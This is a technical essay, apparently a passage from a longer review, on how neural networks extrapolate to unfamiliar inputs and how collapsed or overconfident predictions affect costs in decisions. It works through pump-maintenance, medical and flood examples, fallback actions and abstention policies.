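The experiments used ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 128 units each. They covered three toy problems with one input: a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training data, networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the predictions of networks with it soon leveled off. The position of the normalization layer made little difference.

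In the second experiment, the researchers predicted a measure of protein structure from nine chemical and physical features. They trained the models on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms and tested them on larger ones. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average label of the test set. On familiar proteins, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.61. On larger proteins, the networks with layer normalization scored 0.50, the network without it scored 0.31, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, scored 0.27.

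A constant prediction can't have an R² above zero, so the normalized networks' outputs on larger proteins were bounded but had not collapsed. In its usual form, XGBoost also makes bounded predictions, because each tree returns one of a fixed set of values. Its low score shows that a bound alone doesn't make predictions accurate.

The third experiment predicted age from photographs of faces. The training set covered four ethnic categories, and the unfamiliar test set covered a fifth, labeled "Others". The networks performed about equally well on the familiar categories. On the unfamiliar one, the network with layer normalization before the first hidden layer had an R² of 0.47, and the one with it before both layers had 0.42. The network with it only before the second layer did worse, but still clearly better than the network without layer normalization.

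### Bounded but wrong

A bounded prediction can be less accurate than the OCS. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a tanh network to compute sin(x) between −π and π. Between π and 3π, its output leveled off, and its average error was 156% of the average size of the true values. The OCS is zero here because the sine's positive and negative values cancel out over the training range. Always predicting zero would have given a smaller error of 100%.

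A network of the same design that received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs had an error of 0.3% on the new range. Both networks had errors of about 0.3% on the training range, so those errors didn't show which network would extrapolate correctly.

Aguilar and colleagues prove a more general version of this problem. Suppose two possible relations differ by only about 0.01 within the training range, the labels contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and there are 100 examples. Any method that uses these examples to choose between the relations will be right at most about 60% of the time for at least one of them. Outside the training range, the relations may diverge by any amount. This limits what layer normalization can achieve, because predictions that level off are right for only some relations.

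### Unfamiliar inputs that strengthen the signal

Kang and colleagues found two cases with high-dimensional inputs in which predictions did not move toward the OCS as the inputs became less familiar. In the first, they altered images of handwritten digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's loss. The altered images were less familiar than the originals, but the network's predictions for them were farther from the OCS, and their features were larger at every layer.

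One explanation for the usual drift is that unfamiliar features align poorly with the weights, so the signal fades. A deliberate change to the input can improve the alignment. For example, a score might depend on 784 pixels, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05. Changing every pixel by 0.1, up or down at random, typically moves the score by about 0.14 because most of the effects cancel out. If the direction of each change matches the sign of the pixel's weight, the score moves by 3.92. Having more inputs increases the effect of aligned changes relative to random ones.

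The second exception arose without an attacker, in networks that estimated age from faces. Their predictions moved toward the OCS when the researchers blurred the photographs. When the researchers added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the features grew and the predicted ages rose, moving away from the OCS. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture, which noise adds and blur removes, as a sign of wrinkles, but they aren't sure this is the reason.

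Even without unusually large features, an unfamiliar input can produce a confident output if its features resemble those of a familiar class. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) summarizes a 2021 analysis by Tim Pearce and colleagues, who considered this overlap a more important cause of failed uncertainty estimates than unbounded extrapolation.

### Which failure to expect

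Rocha and colleagues expect outputs to diverge when a network without normalization predicts an unbounded quantity from a few inputs. They expect outputs to stay bounded or approach a constant when a softmax limits the outputs, when normalization limits the features, or when a high-dimensional input loses its signal and the biases mainly determine the output.

These conditions are only a partial guide. A softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but they can still approach 0 or 1, as in the blood-test example. Normalization doesn't seem necessary for the signal to fade, since Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinkage in networks without it.

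The number of input variables may be more informative. Ziomek and colleagues point out that when there are very many, most pairs of training examples are nearly perpendicular, so the conditions that guarantee runaway outputs in their theory rarely hold. Images also have a limited range of pixel values, so Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly apply to them. But having many input variables offers less protection if one of them can keep growing, like the date in Hoffmann and Klein's model.

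The effect of a growing signal depends on the loss and the output layer. With squared error, the prediction grows without limit, while with cross-entropy, a probability approaches 1. Many networks trained with a Gaussian likelihood output the logarithm of the variance, so a linear trend in that output changes the variance exponentially. If the logarithm falls by 0.5 per unit of input, a standard deviation of 5 at the edge of the data shrinks to 0.4 ten units farther out. Growing features can also reduce confidence. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how cells respond to genetic changes, uses an output layer that measures how common similar features were in training. It includes a proof that this measure of evidence approaches zero as the input to a ReLU network grows.

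The failures also differ in how easily people notice them. A simple range check would catch an estimated age of 400 but not an estimate of 35 for a man of 70, in line with Rocha and colleagues' warning about plausible constants. With classifiers, a collapsed output can be easier to notice than an overconfident one, because it shows uncertainty if the classes were about equally common in training, whereas a mistaken probability of 99.9% looks like any other confident prediction.

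The type of shift can matter more than any of these design choices. The experiments on faces suggest that the signal weakens when a shift removes details the network relies on and strengthens when a shift adds or exaggerates them. Blur and impulse noise had opposite effects on the same networks, with the same loss and the same number of inputs, so nobody could have predicted both results from the design alone. Kang and colleagues say they don't yet know which properties of a shift determine whether predictions will approach the OCS. Architecture, loss and input size are therefore a reasonable starting point for choosing tests, but a developer still needs to run the network on examples of each kind of shift it is likely to encounter.

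## What an uninformative prediction costs

Collapsed and falsely confident outputs may both fail to distinguish between cases, but they can lead to different actions and so to different losses. Suppose a company has 1,000 pumps, and 10% of them will fail this year unless someone services them. Servicing a pump costs 1 unit and prevents it from failing, while each failure costs 5 units. Servicing is worth its cost when a pump's probability of failing is above 0.2.

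The company could use any of three models to choose which pumps to service. An informative model gives 100 of the pumps a 0.7 probability of failing and the other 900 a probability of 1/30. These probabilities are correct, since 70 of the 100 pumps and 30 of the 900 would fail without servicing. A constant model, whose output has collapsed to the base rate, gives every pump a probability of 0.1. A falsely confident model gives 100 pumps a probability of 0.91 and the rest 0.01. But those 100 pumps are effectively a random sample, so 10% of each group would fail without servicing.

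| Model | Pumps serviced | Failures | Cost per pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 100 | 30 | 0.25 |
| Constant | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Falsely confident | 100 | 90 | 0.55 |

With perfect foresight, the company would service only the 100 pumps that were going to fail, at a cost of 0.10 per pump. Replacing the informative model with the constant one doubles the cost from 0.25 to 0.50. The falsely confident model costs slightly more than the constant one, because the company pays 100 units for servicing but prevents only 10 failures, which saves 50 units.

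### Calibrated but uninformative

The constant model is perfectly calibrated, like the predictor that gave every patient a 30% probability of pneumonia. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that the best possible predictor is also calibrated, so you can't tell the two apart by calibration alone. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains that you can learn from calibrated predictions how many events in a set will occur, but not which ones.

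Whether a model appears calibrated also depends on which pumps you check. Over all 1,000 pumps, the falsely confident model predicts 91 + 9 = 100 failures, which is correct. The company would see the error only if it checked the two groups separately, because the model predicts 91 failures among the 100 pumps it gives 0.91, and only 10 would fail. The constant model would pass both checks. It would fail a check on the 100 pumps that the informative model gives 0.7, because the constant model predicts 10 failures there and 70 would occur. Gopalan and Hu describe a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires calibration within many subgroups as well as overall, but someone has to choose the subgroups.

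Calibration does make costs predictable. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, explain that people who treat calibrated predictions as true probabilities when making decisions will, on average, lose exactly as much as they expected. The company expects to pay 0.50 per pump with the constant model and does, but with the falsely confident model it expects to pay 0.145 and pays 0.55.

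Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, call this difference the cost gap and measured it for weather forecasts in several simulated decisions, including how much power a wind farm should promise to deliver. Forecasts many days ahead were so uncertain that shutting down the turbines often had the lowest expected cost. A shutdown has a fixed cost, so the cost gap was then zero. A small cost gap can therefore mean that the forecast has stopped affecting the decision. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, make a similar distinction, associating calibration with how far people can trust predictions and accuracy with how useful the predictions are.

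### Comparing predictors across decisions

Other users of the same predictions may have very different costs from the company's. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell developed a way to compare predictors that covers all such users. By his definition, one calibrated predictor is more informative than another if using it gives an average payoff at least as high in every decision problem. The informative pump model meets this condition against the constant one, because a user can always ignore the two groups and treat every pump the same.

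Many pairs of predictors have no such order, because each is better for some decisions. For example, Raeth and Ludwig compared a machine-learning weather model with a conventional one and found similar scores for temperature forecasts 15 days ahead. In simulated decisions about protecting crops from frost, however, the machine-learning model led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy crops and up to 11% higher for sensitive ones.

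Blackwell's comparison applies only to calibrated predictors. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) extends it to miscalibrated ones, beginning with an example in which it rains on half of all days. One forecast is always 50%, which is perfectly calibrated. Another is 100% on 99% of rainy days and 0% on 99% of dry days. On the remaining days it is 49% or 51%, but it rains on 51% of the days with a 49% forecast and on 49% of the days with a 51% forecast.

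The miscalibrated forecast is at least as good for every decision, and usually much better. Suppose covering an outdoor market costs 1, and rain on an uncovered market costs 4. The organizer should cover the market when the chance of rain is above 25%. With the constant forecast, the organizer covers it every day, at an average cost of 1. With the miscalibrated forecast, the organizer covers it on 50.5% of days and it never rains on an uncovered market, so the average cost is 0.505. The miscalibration has no effect here because 49% and 51% are both above 25%. If covering the market cost 2, the threshold would be 50% and the errors would lead to wrong choices, but they would add only 0.0004 to the average cost.

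To measure how much more one predictor is worth than another, Feng and colleagues define the informativeness gap. It is the largest advantage in average payoff that one predictor has over the other in any decision problem where each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes. Without some such limit, multiplying all the payoffs by 1,000 would multiply the gap by 1,000. They prove that it is enough to check one threshold at a time. Their formula simplifies if we let a miss cost 1 and intervening cost t. The average cost of acting on a predictor's output p is then

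K(t) = t × P(p > t) + P(p ≤ t and the event occurs)

and the informativeness gap of predictor A over predictor B is

2 × the maximum over t of [K_B(t) − K_A(t)]

The factor of 2 appears because the limit on payoffs allows twice as much to be at stake as in this simple decision.

For the pumps, the informative model has a gap of 0.12 over the constant model, and its advantage is greatest when t equals the base rate of 0.1. The gap in the other direction is zero, so the constant model is never better, whatever the costs. The constant model has a gap of 0.162 over the falsely confident one, and the gap in the other direction is again zero.

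A gap measured from a constant prediction at the true base rate is the same as an earlier measure, the U-calibration error from *U-Calibration* (2023). People who act on a predictor with a low U-calibration error won't do much worse than if they took the best single action every time, whatever their payoffs. The constant pump model has an error of exactly zero, so even a calibration measure based on decisions doesn't show that a model is uninformative.

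Feng and colleagues also measured the gap for four language models that forecast rain and Bitcoin price changes. In one rain task, Qwen-Plus had a slightly lower calibration error than Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (0.358 versus 0.365), but Gemini's gap over Qwen was 0.215, while Qwen's gap over Gemini was only 0.082. They then applied six standard corrections for miscalibration. After temperature scaling, the original predictions had a gap of more than 0.05 over the corrected ones in nearly half the cases. Temperature scaling keeps predictions in the same order, so the harm must come from moving some of them to the wrong side of a threshold.

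### When a miss costs more

Suppose each pump failure costs 20 instead of 5. The threshold for servicing a pump falls to 1/20, or 0.05. The constant prediction of 0.1 is now above the threshold, so the company services every pump. The falsely confident model still gives 900 pumps a failure probability of 0.01, so the company doesn't service them and 90 of them fail.

The table compares the models on relative economic value, a measure that weather forecasters use. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of extreme-rain forecasts, defines it so that a perfect forecast scores 1, the best strategy based on the base rate alone scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

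| Model | Cost per pump, miss costs 5 | Relative value | Cost per pump, miss costs 20 | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Falsely confident | 0.55 | −0.13 | 1.90 | −1.00 |

These values assume that the company takes each probability at face value. *MW-Nowcast* instead uses the best threshold for each forecast, which can hide false confidence. If the company could choose any threshold for the falsely confident model, it would choose one so high or so low that the predictions made no difference, and both negative values would rise to zero.

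Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, compared exaggerated and muted predictions more systematically. They simulated groups of 500,000 patients with known risks and stretched or compressed the predicted risks without changing their order or making them too high or too low overall. They called a model harmful if it was less useful than treating everyone or treating no one. Exaggerated risks were harmful at some thresholds, mostly those far from the event rate. Muted risks, which were too close to the event rate, were less useful than correct ones but never harmful.

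Suppose a prediction lies between the base rate and the true probability. Acting on it differs from acting on the base rate only if the decision threshold lies between the base rate and the prediction. In that case, the true probability is on the same side of the threshold as the prediction, so changing the action is correct.

This reasoning contradicts a claim in Feng and colleagues' paper. They describe a forecast of 99% on every rainy day and 1% on every dry day, and state that for some decisions it is worse than a constant forecast of 50%. That appears to be a mistake. If a 1% chance of rain is enough to justify a precaution, a user will take it needlessly on dry days, but they would also take it every day with the constant forecast. The paper's own formula gives the constant forecast no advantage over the other one.

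Exaggerated predictions can also be harmless if they stay on the correct side of the threshold. Suppose the informative pump model gave probabilities of 0.99 and 0.001 instead of 0.7 and 1/30. With a miss cost of 5 or 20, the company would service the same pumps and pay the same amount. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can support the best decisions at a given threshold even if it is miscalibrated elsewhere. But if a miss costs 50, the threshold is 0.02. The true probability of 1/30 is above that, so the company should service every pump, at a cost of 1.00 each. If it relied on the exaggerated prediction of 0.001, it would leave 900 pumps unserviced and pay an average of 1.60 per pump.

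At a miss cost of 50, even the correctly calibrated informative model is no more useful than the constant one, because both lead the company to service every pump. *External validation and logistic recalibration of POSSUM and P-POSSUM* reports a similar result for a surgical risk score tested on patients who had liver operations. At thresholds from 5% to 50%, the recalibrated score was never more useful than assuming that every patient would have significant complications. The published figures imply that about 75% of patients did have them, so even a patient with below-average risk could easily exceed all of those thresholds.

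In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, about 15% of participants had a cardiovascular event. The model was more useful than treating everyone or treating no one at every risk threshold from 5% to about 38%.

### When the base rate is out of date

So far the constant model has predicted the correct base rate. Now suppose a miss costs 5 again, but the failure rate has risen to 30% while the prediction has stayed at 0.1. The prediction is still below the threshold of 0.2, so the company services nothing and pays 1.50 per pump, whereas servicing every pump would cost 1.00 each. Because the company believed the prediction, it budgeted only 0.50 per pump.

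An out-of-date base rate changes the action only when the threshold lies between the old rate and the new one. The added cost per case is then the difference between the expected cost of not intervening (the new rate times the cost of a miss) and the cost of intervening, which here is 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5. If the failure rate had risen only to 18%, below the 20% threshold, servicing nothing would still have been the best single policy, although failures would have cost more.

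The base rate a model learns in training can be wrong for the patients it is used on. Flores and colleagues point out that developers often train medical models on data in which the classes are more balanced than in practice. If half of the training examples are positive, a collapsed output will be about 0.5, whatever the rate among real patients. If the true rate is 1% and the costs are the same as before, acting on that output means intervening in every case, which costs an average of 1.00 per case, compared with 0.05 for doing nothing.

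If the new base rate is known, Bayes' rule can correct the predictions by multiplying each prediction's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. When the rate rises from 10% to 30%, the factor is (0.3/0.7)/(0.1/0.9), or about 3.9. The constant prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the company correctly services everything. The informative model's predictions rise from 0.7 to 0.9 and from 1/30 to about 0.12. This correction assumes that failing pumps are more common but give the same readings as before. It is wrong if the relation between the readings and the outcomes has changed in some other way.

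The informative model needs the correction less urgently. As failures become more common, more pumps show the warning signs it has learned, and it gives its higher prediction to about 233 of them. With a miss cost of 5, it costs 0.68 per pump with or without the correction, but with a miss cost of 20, the correction raises the lower prediction above the threshold and reduces the cost from 2.03 to 1.00. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a study of computer-aided cancer detection, lists both recalibration and the decision rule among the steps that need special care when disease rates change.

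Van Calster and Vickers describe a real case in which the base rate changed and predictions were also too extreme. They developed a model on 150 Norwegian patients who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer. It predicted whether the remaining tissue was benign, in which case surgery would bring no benefit. The tissue was benign in 52% of these patients, but when they tested the model on 315 American patients, it was benign in only 27%. The model was less useful than classifying everyone's tissue as benign at thresholds up to 0.15, and less useful than classifying no one's as benign at thresholds between 0.65 and 0.90. Recalibrating the model on the American data removed both problems.

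### Risk aversion with a constant prediction

A risk-averse company may act differently on the same constant prediction. With the original base rate of 10% and a miss cost of 5, a risk-neutral company leaves each pump alone, because the expected cost of doing so is 0.50 and servicing costs 1. A company that minimizes CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes for each pump services every pump instead. Doing nothing has a CVaR of 5, because the worst tenth of outcomes are all failures, while servicing has a CVaR of 1. Servicing every pump avoids the failures but doubles the average cost per pump from 0.50 to 1.00.

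For probabilities up to 0.1, the CVaR of doing nothing is 50 times the predicted probability, so this company services any pump with a predicted probability above 0.02. The informative model's lower prediction, 1/30, is above that threshold, so the company services every pump, just as it does with the constant model, and the informative model is worth no more to it. The falsely confident model's prediction of 0.01 is below the threshold, so the company still leaves those 900 pumps alone and 90 of them fail.

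The result also depends on applying CVaR to each pump separately. If the company cares about its total cost for the year and the pumps fail independently, low costs on some pumps will largely offset high costs on others. With 1,000 pumps and no servicing, the average cost in the worst tenth of years is about 0.58 per pump. That is below the 1.00 cost of servicing, so the company would do nothing after all. If a single cause such as a power surge could make many pumps fail together, the costs would offset each other less and the case for servicing would be stronger.

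### A mean that hides the tail

When a model predicts a quantity instead of a probability, the best action often depends on how likely a rare extreme is. Suppose a river's highest level tomorrow has a mean of 2.0 m and a standard deviation of 1.0 m, and a flood wall is 3.5 m high. Someone given only the mean would expect the water to stay well below the top of the wall. But the top is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so if the level is normally distributed, the water has a 6.7% chance of overtopping it. Putting up temporary barriers that would prevent the damage is therefore worthwhile if a flood would cost more than about 15 times as much as the barriers.

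A mean-only forecast would be the same for this river and a safer one. If the mean were unchanged but the standard deviation were 0.5 m, the probability would be 0.13%, about fifty times lower.

Adding a spread solves this problem but doesn't make the forecast informative. Suppose the forecast for every day is a mean of 2.0 m and a standard deviation of 1.0 m, and the river's levels follow that distribution over the long run. The 6.7% chance of overtopping is then correct on average, but it is the same before a storm as in a dry week. A better forecast might have a mean that varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.8 m, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 m. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, these forecasts fit the same long-run distribution. The chance of overtopping is now 0.6% on a day with a forecast mean of 2.0 m and 31% on a day with a mean of 3.2 m, so the town can use its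 barriers only on high-risk days.

If the town received only the daily mean, it would still miss many of these days. A mean of 3.2 m is below the wall, but the chance of a flood is almost one in three. The river would exceed 3.5 m on 6.7% of days, while the forecast mean would exceed 3.5 m on 3.0%. Real forecasts can understate extremes in the same way.

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared the economic value of a single-value forecast with that of an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty. For unusually warm temperatures one day ahead, the ensemble had positive value for users whose cost of protection was between 1% and 71% of the potential loss, compared with 6% to 56% for the single forecast. Users whose precautions were very cheap relative to the potential loss, like the town behind the flood wall, therefore benefited only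 from the ensemble. For unusual heat or cold ten days ahead, the highest relative value that any user could get was 0.26 to 0.27 from the ensemble and 0.04 to 0.05 from the single forecast.

### When collapse is safer than false confidence

If a falsely confident model effectively flags cases at random, its cost is a mixture of the costs of two simple policies. Let f be the share of cases it flags, π the event rate, C the cost of intervening and L the cost of a miss. The cost per case is

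f × C + (1 − f) × π × L

where C is the cost of always intervening and πL is the cost of never doing so. A constant prediction at the correct base rate leads to the cheaper of these two policies, so random flags can't do better. The difference is small when the two policies cost about the same or when the flags happen to favor the cheaper one. At a miss cost of 20, the falsely confident pump model leaves 90% of the pumps to the more expensive policy, which is why its cost is nearly double the constant model's.

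A constant prediction based on an out-of-date base rate can lead to the more expensive policy in every case. When the failure rate rises to 30% and the prediction stays at 0.1, the constant model costs 1.50 per pump and the falsely confident one costs 1.45. The falsely confident model does slightly better because its random flags lead the company to service some of the pumps.

Collapse also loses its advantage when the company doesn't have the staff to service every pump. Suppose a miss costs 20 and the company can service only 100 pumps. The constant prediction implies that every pump needs servicing, so it gives no reason to choose one over another. If the company picks 100 at random, it pays 1.90 per pump, the same as with the falsely confident model. With the informative model, it still pays 0.70 per pump.

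Most overconfident models have some ability to find the right cases, and even a modest ability can make one better than a collapsed model. Suppose an overconfident model flags 100 pumps, the company services only those, and a share q of them would have failed without service. With the original failure rate of 10% and a miss cost of 5, the cost per pump is 0.6 − 0.5q, which is below the constant model's 0.50 if q is above 20%. The overconfident model could therefore give the flagged pumps a 91% probability of failing when the true figure is 25% and still be the better choice. With a miss cost of 20, the cost per pump is 2.1 − 2q and the constant model's is 1.00, so q would have to be above 55%.

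## How the training objective sets the fallback action

When a model's output has collapsed to its constant, the decision rule selects the same action in every case, called the fallback action. The pump company's fallback action was to service nothing when a failure cost 5 units and everything when a failure cost 20. Developers rarely choose a fallback action directly, because it follows from the training data, the loss and the decision rule. Two models that perform about equally well on familiar inputs can therefore lead to very different actions on unfamiliar ones.

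### A classifier and a reward model

Kang and colleagues demonstrate this with CIFAR10, which has ten equally common classes. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A standard classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the system names the most probable one. A reward model instead predicts eleven rewards, one for naming each class and one for abstaining, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

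The researchers train the reward model with squared error, so its optimal constant solution (OCS) is the average reward of each action:

naming any one class: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

abstaining: 0

A collapsed reward model therefore abstains, while a collapsed classifier assigns each class a probability of about 10% but still selects one. If it is right one time in ten, its average reward is −3.5.

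This difference is hard to see on familiar images. A classifier that answers every time and is right 95% of the time averages a reward of 0.75 per image. Suppose a reward model is equally accurate but abstains on 6 of every 100 images, half of which it would have gotten wrong. It averages 0.84. If accuracy falls to 40% on unfamiliar images, the classifier averages −2 per image, while a system that always abstains gets 0.

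The reward model starts abstaining well before its output has fully collapsed. Suppose it predicts a reward of 1 for the correct class of a familiar image, and an unfamiliar version of the image moves every output a fraction λ of the way to the OCS. The highest predicted reward is then 1 − 4.5λ, which is negative once λ exceeds about 22%, so the system abstains. At smaller values of λ it still answers, even if the image is already hard to recognize.

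### The reward-prediction experiment

Kang and colleagues compared the standard classifier, the reward model and a third policy they call the oracle on CIFAR10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, using the same payoffs throughout. The oracle was a classifier with a confidence threshold. They calibrated it on the unfamiliar test set using temperature scaling, then calculated the best threshold from the payoffs. The other two policies had no access to the test set or the payoff rule, although the reward model's training examples included the rewards.

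All three policies earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the shift grew, the oracle and the reward model abstained more often, while the classifier almost never did. The reward model's advantage over the classifier also grew, and was large compared with the gap between the reward model and the oracle.

Kang and colleagues write that reward prediction is probably no better than the leading methods for selective classification. They wanted to show that the OCS affects how a system acts on unfamiliar inputs, and their experiment supports that. The experiment is weaker evidence for training a reward model, because the standard classifier had no practical way to abstain.

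A stronger comparison would use a classifier that answers only when its highest probability is above 0.8, the threshold these payoffs imply. The experiment applied such a rule only in the oracle, which also had extra calibration. In principle, the threshold should do as well as the reward model. This classifier would also abstain when its output collapsed to 10% per class, and it would need no retraining.

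The threshold is also hard to beat in practice, according to a large study cited by Rabanser and Papernot (2025) in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*. In their own tests on CIFAR100, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Averaging five separately trained networks improved that separation more.

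Neither approach is reliable under every shift, however. Rabanser and Papernot also tested classifiers on corrupted CIFAR10 images and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, the classifiers became worse at abstaining on the difficult images and were often confidently wrong. A safe fallback action doesn't prevent these errors, because the system takes it only when the output has collapsed. Suppose a system abstains on 80 of 100 corrupted images and gets only 12 of the other 20 right. Its average reward is −0.2, so it would have done better to abstain on all 100.

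### When one class dominates

The fallback action changes if one class makes up 90% of the training data. The average reward for naming that class is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5

A collapsed reward model predicts a higher reward for naming the common class than the 0 for abstaining, so it names the common class. A collapsed classifier with a threshold of 0.8 does the same. If 90% of the moles in a training set are benign, for example, both systems would classify an unfamiliar mole as benign.

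Naming the common class earns 0.5 on average if that class is as common among unfamiliar cases as among familiar ones. But unusual-looking moles may be dangerous more often than ordinary ones. If only 60% of them are benign, calling them benign earns −1 on average.

Balancing the classes in training can change the fallback action, but correcting the outputs for the true base rate may change it back. With two equally common classes, a collapsed classifier gives each one 50%, so a system with a 0.8 threshold abstains. If the developer then uses Bayes' rule to correct for the true base rate, the common class's 50% becomes 90% and the system answers again. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 4 to 10 would also make abstaining the fallback, since the average reward for naming the common class would be −0.1. However, it would also raise the confidence threshold to 0.91, so the system would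 answer fewer familiar cases.

### When the rewards come from expert decisions

To calculate an average reward of −3.5, Kang and colleagues needed to know the reward for every answer to every training image, including the nine wrong ones. Historical records usually contain only the result of the action somebody took. With such records, the OCS for an action is its average reward in the cases where somebody chose it.

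Suppose a hospital scores a successful operation as +1, a failed one as −4 and not operating as 0. Its surgeons choose their patients carefully, and 95% of their operations succeed. The average recorded reward for operating is 0.95 − 0.05 × 4, or 0.75, so a collapsed reward model recommends operating. Operating stays the fallback unless more than 20% of the recorded operations failed.

The average is misleading because it describes only the patients the surgeons selected. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are good candidates, with a 95% chance of success, and the other 800 have a 30% chance. If the surgeons operate only on the good candidates, their recorded success rate will be 95%. Operating on all 1,000 patients would succeed only 43% of the time, for an average reward of −1.85.

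Including some of the harder cases may not change the fallback. If the surgeons also operate on 40 of the other 800 patients, the records contain 202 successes in 240 operations, and the average reward is still positive, at 0.21. A network could learn that patients like those 40 do badly, and so predict well for familiar patients. But the OCS does not depend on the patient's characteristics, so a collapsed output would still favor operating.

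Reweighting the records can correct this. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* describes the standard method, which gives more weight to actions that the original decision-makers rarely chose in similar cases. <br>

Here, each of the 40 harder patients would count 20 times, since the surgeons operated on one in 20 of that group. The average reward would then be −1.85, and the fallback would be not operating. But *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) also warns that large weights make the estimates unstable. One more success among the 40 patients would raise the average by 0.1. If the surgeons had never operated on such patients, reweighting couldn't help.

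Reweighting also requires records of whatever influenced the surgeons' choices. If surgeons judged frailty at the bedside and didn't write it down, even predictions for familiar patients could be wrong. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that in such cases, the recorded results of an action differ from the results if a new policy assigned it.

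*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that records are often selective in this way, coming only from qualified decision-makers or from settings where someone intervenes to prevent catastrophes. This can help on familiar inputs. The study found that algorithms trained on expert records could learn good policies even when the recorded rewards were wrong, because staying close to the experts' behavior was enough. For an unfamiliar input, the records may contain no expert behavior to stay close to.

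A policy trained to imitate experts collapses to a different constant, the frequency of each action among the experts. If surgeons at a specialist center operate on 70% of their patients, a collapsed imitation policy recommends operating, whatever the payoffs. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) points out that, unlike imitation, a method that learns from rewards can use recorded failures.

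### A check before deployment

A developer can work out the fallback action before anyone uses the system. To do this, they compute the OCS from the training labels and the loss, including any reweighting, and then apply the full decision rule to that constant, including all corrections and thresholds. The developer then has to ask whether the resulting action would be acceptable for a case the model provides no information about.

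For example, in the earlier decision about pneumonia from X-rays, sending home a patient who has the disease has a loss of 100, and treating any patient has a loss of 10. The doctor can also order a further test, which has a loss of 3 and always gives the right answer, and then treat only patients who have the disease. The table shows the expected loss of each action if the output collapses to the base rate in the training data.

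| Base rate in training | Send home | Treat | Test first | Fallback action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 10 | 3.2 | Send home |
| 30% | 30 | 10 | 6 | Test first |
| 75% | 75 | 10 | 10.5 | Treat |

When the training base rate is 2%, the system sends home every patient whose X-ray makes the output collapse. Sending them home is the best choice only if fewer than about 3.3% of those patients have pneumonia. If 15% have it, the expected loss is 15 for sending them home and 4.5 for testing them. A developer who can't rule out such a rate should change the fallback.

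The constant output a network falls back to may differ from the optimal constant solution (OCS), so the developer should also measure it. They can repeat Kang and colleagues' test, which removes the input's signal at a late layer and computes the output from what remains, or run the system on heavily degraded inputs and record its actions.

Developers can also choose the constant. *XQCfD* (2026) does this for systems that first imitate demonstrations and then improve by trial and error. Its network approximates a uniform distribution over actions in unfamiliar states, so the system explores at random instead of repeating an arbitrary action. Random exploration may suit training in a simulator, but it would be a poor fallback for a system that treats patients.

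### When abstaining is dangerous

In the image task, abstaining earns 0 and has no effect on the next image. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that most research on selective classification treats abstention this way, as not answering. A driverless car can't simply decline to answer, because stopping is an action that affects what happens next. Kang and colleagues leave such multistep problems to future research.

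Driving records could also make braking look worse than it is. People often brake because something is going wrong, so recorded outcomes may be worse after braking than after driving on, even if braking helped. A collapsed reward model trained on these records could favor driving on. A collapsed imitation policy could do the same because drivers spend more time driving on than braking.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study policies that imitate an expert and can hand control back partway through a task. They train several policies on the same demonstrations, run one, and hand over control when the others disagree with it too much. In five simulated tasks with altered conditions, this method recovered 51% to 99.8% of the reward the policy would otherwise have lost relative to the expert. It handed over control in at most 6.2% of familiar episodes.

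The timing of the handover matters. In one version of the game Space Invaders, handing over late did worse than not handing over at all, because the expert could no longer recover. In an easy version of Freeway, the expert had taken the same action in every training state, so policies that copied the expert never disagreed and the system never stopped.

Goel and colleagues assume that an expert can take over at any time without penalty, but they acknowledge that a large shift could cause a handover in nearly every episode. A power outage in San Francisco in December 2025 showed that relying on human help can cause delays when many requests arrive at once. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals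 that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that added to congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing others to swerve around them. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

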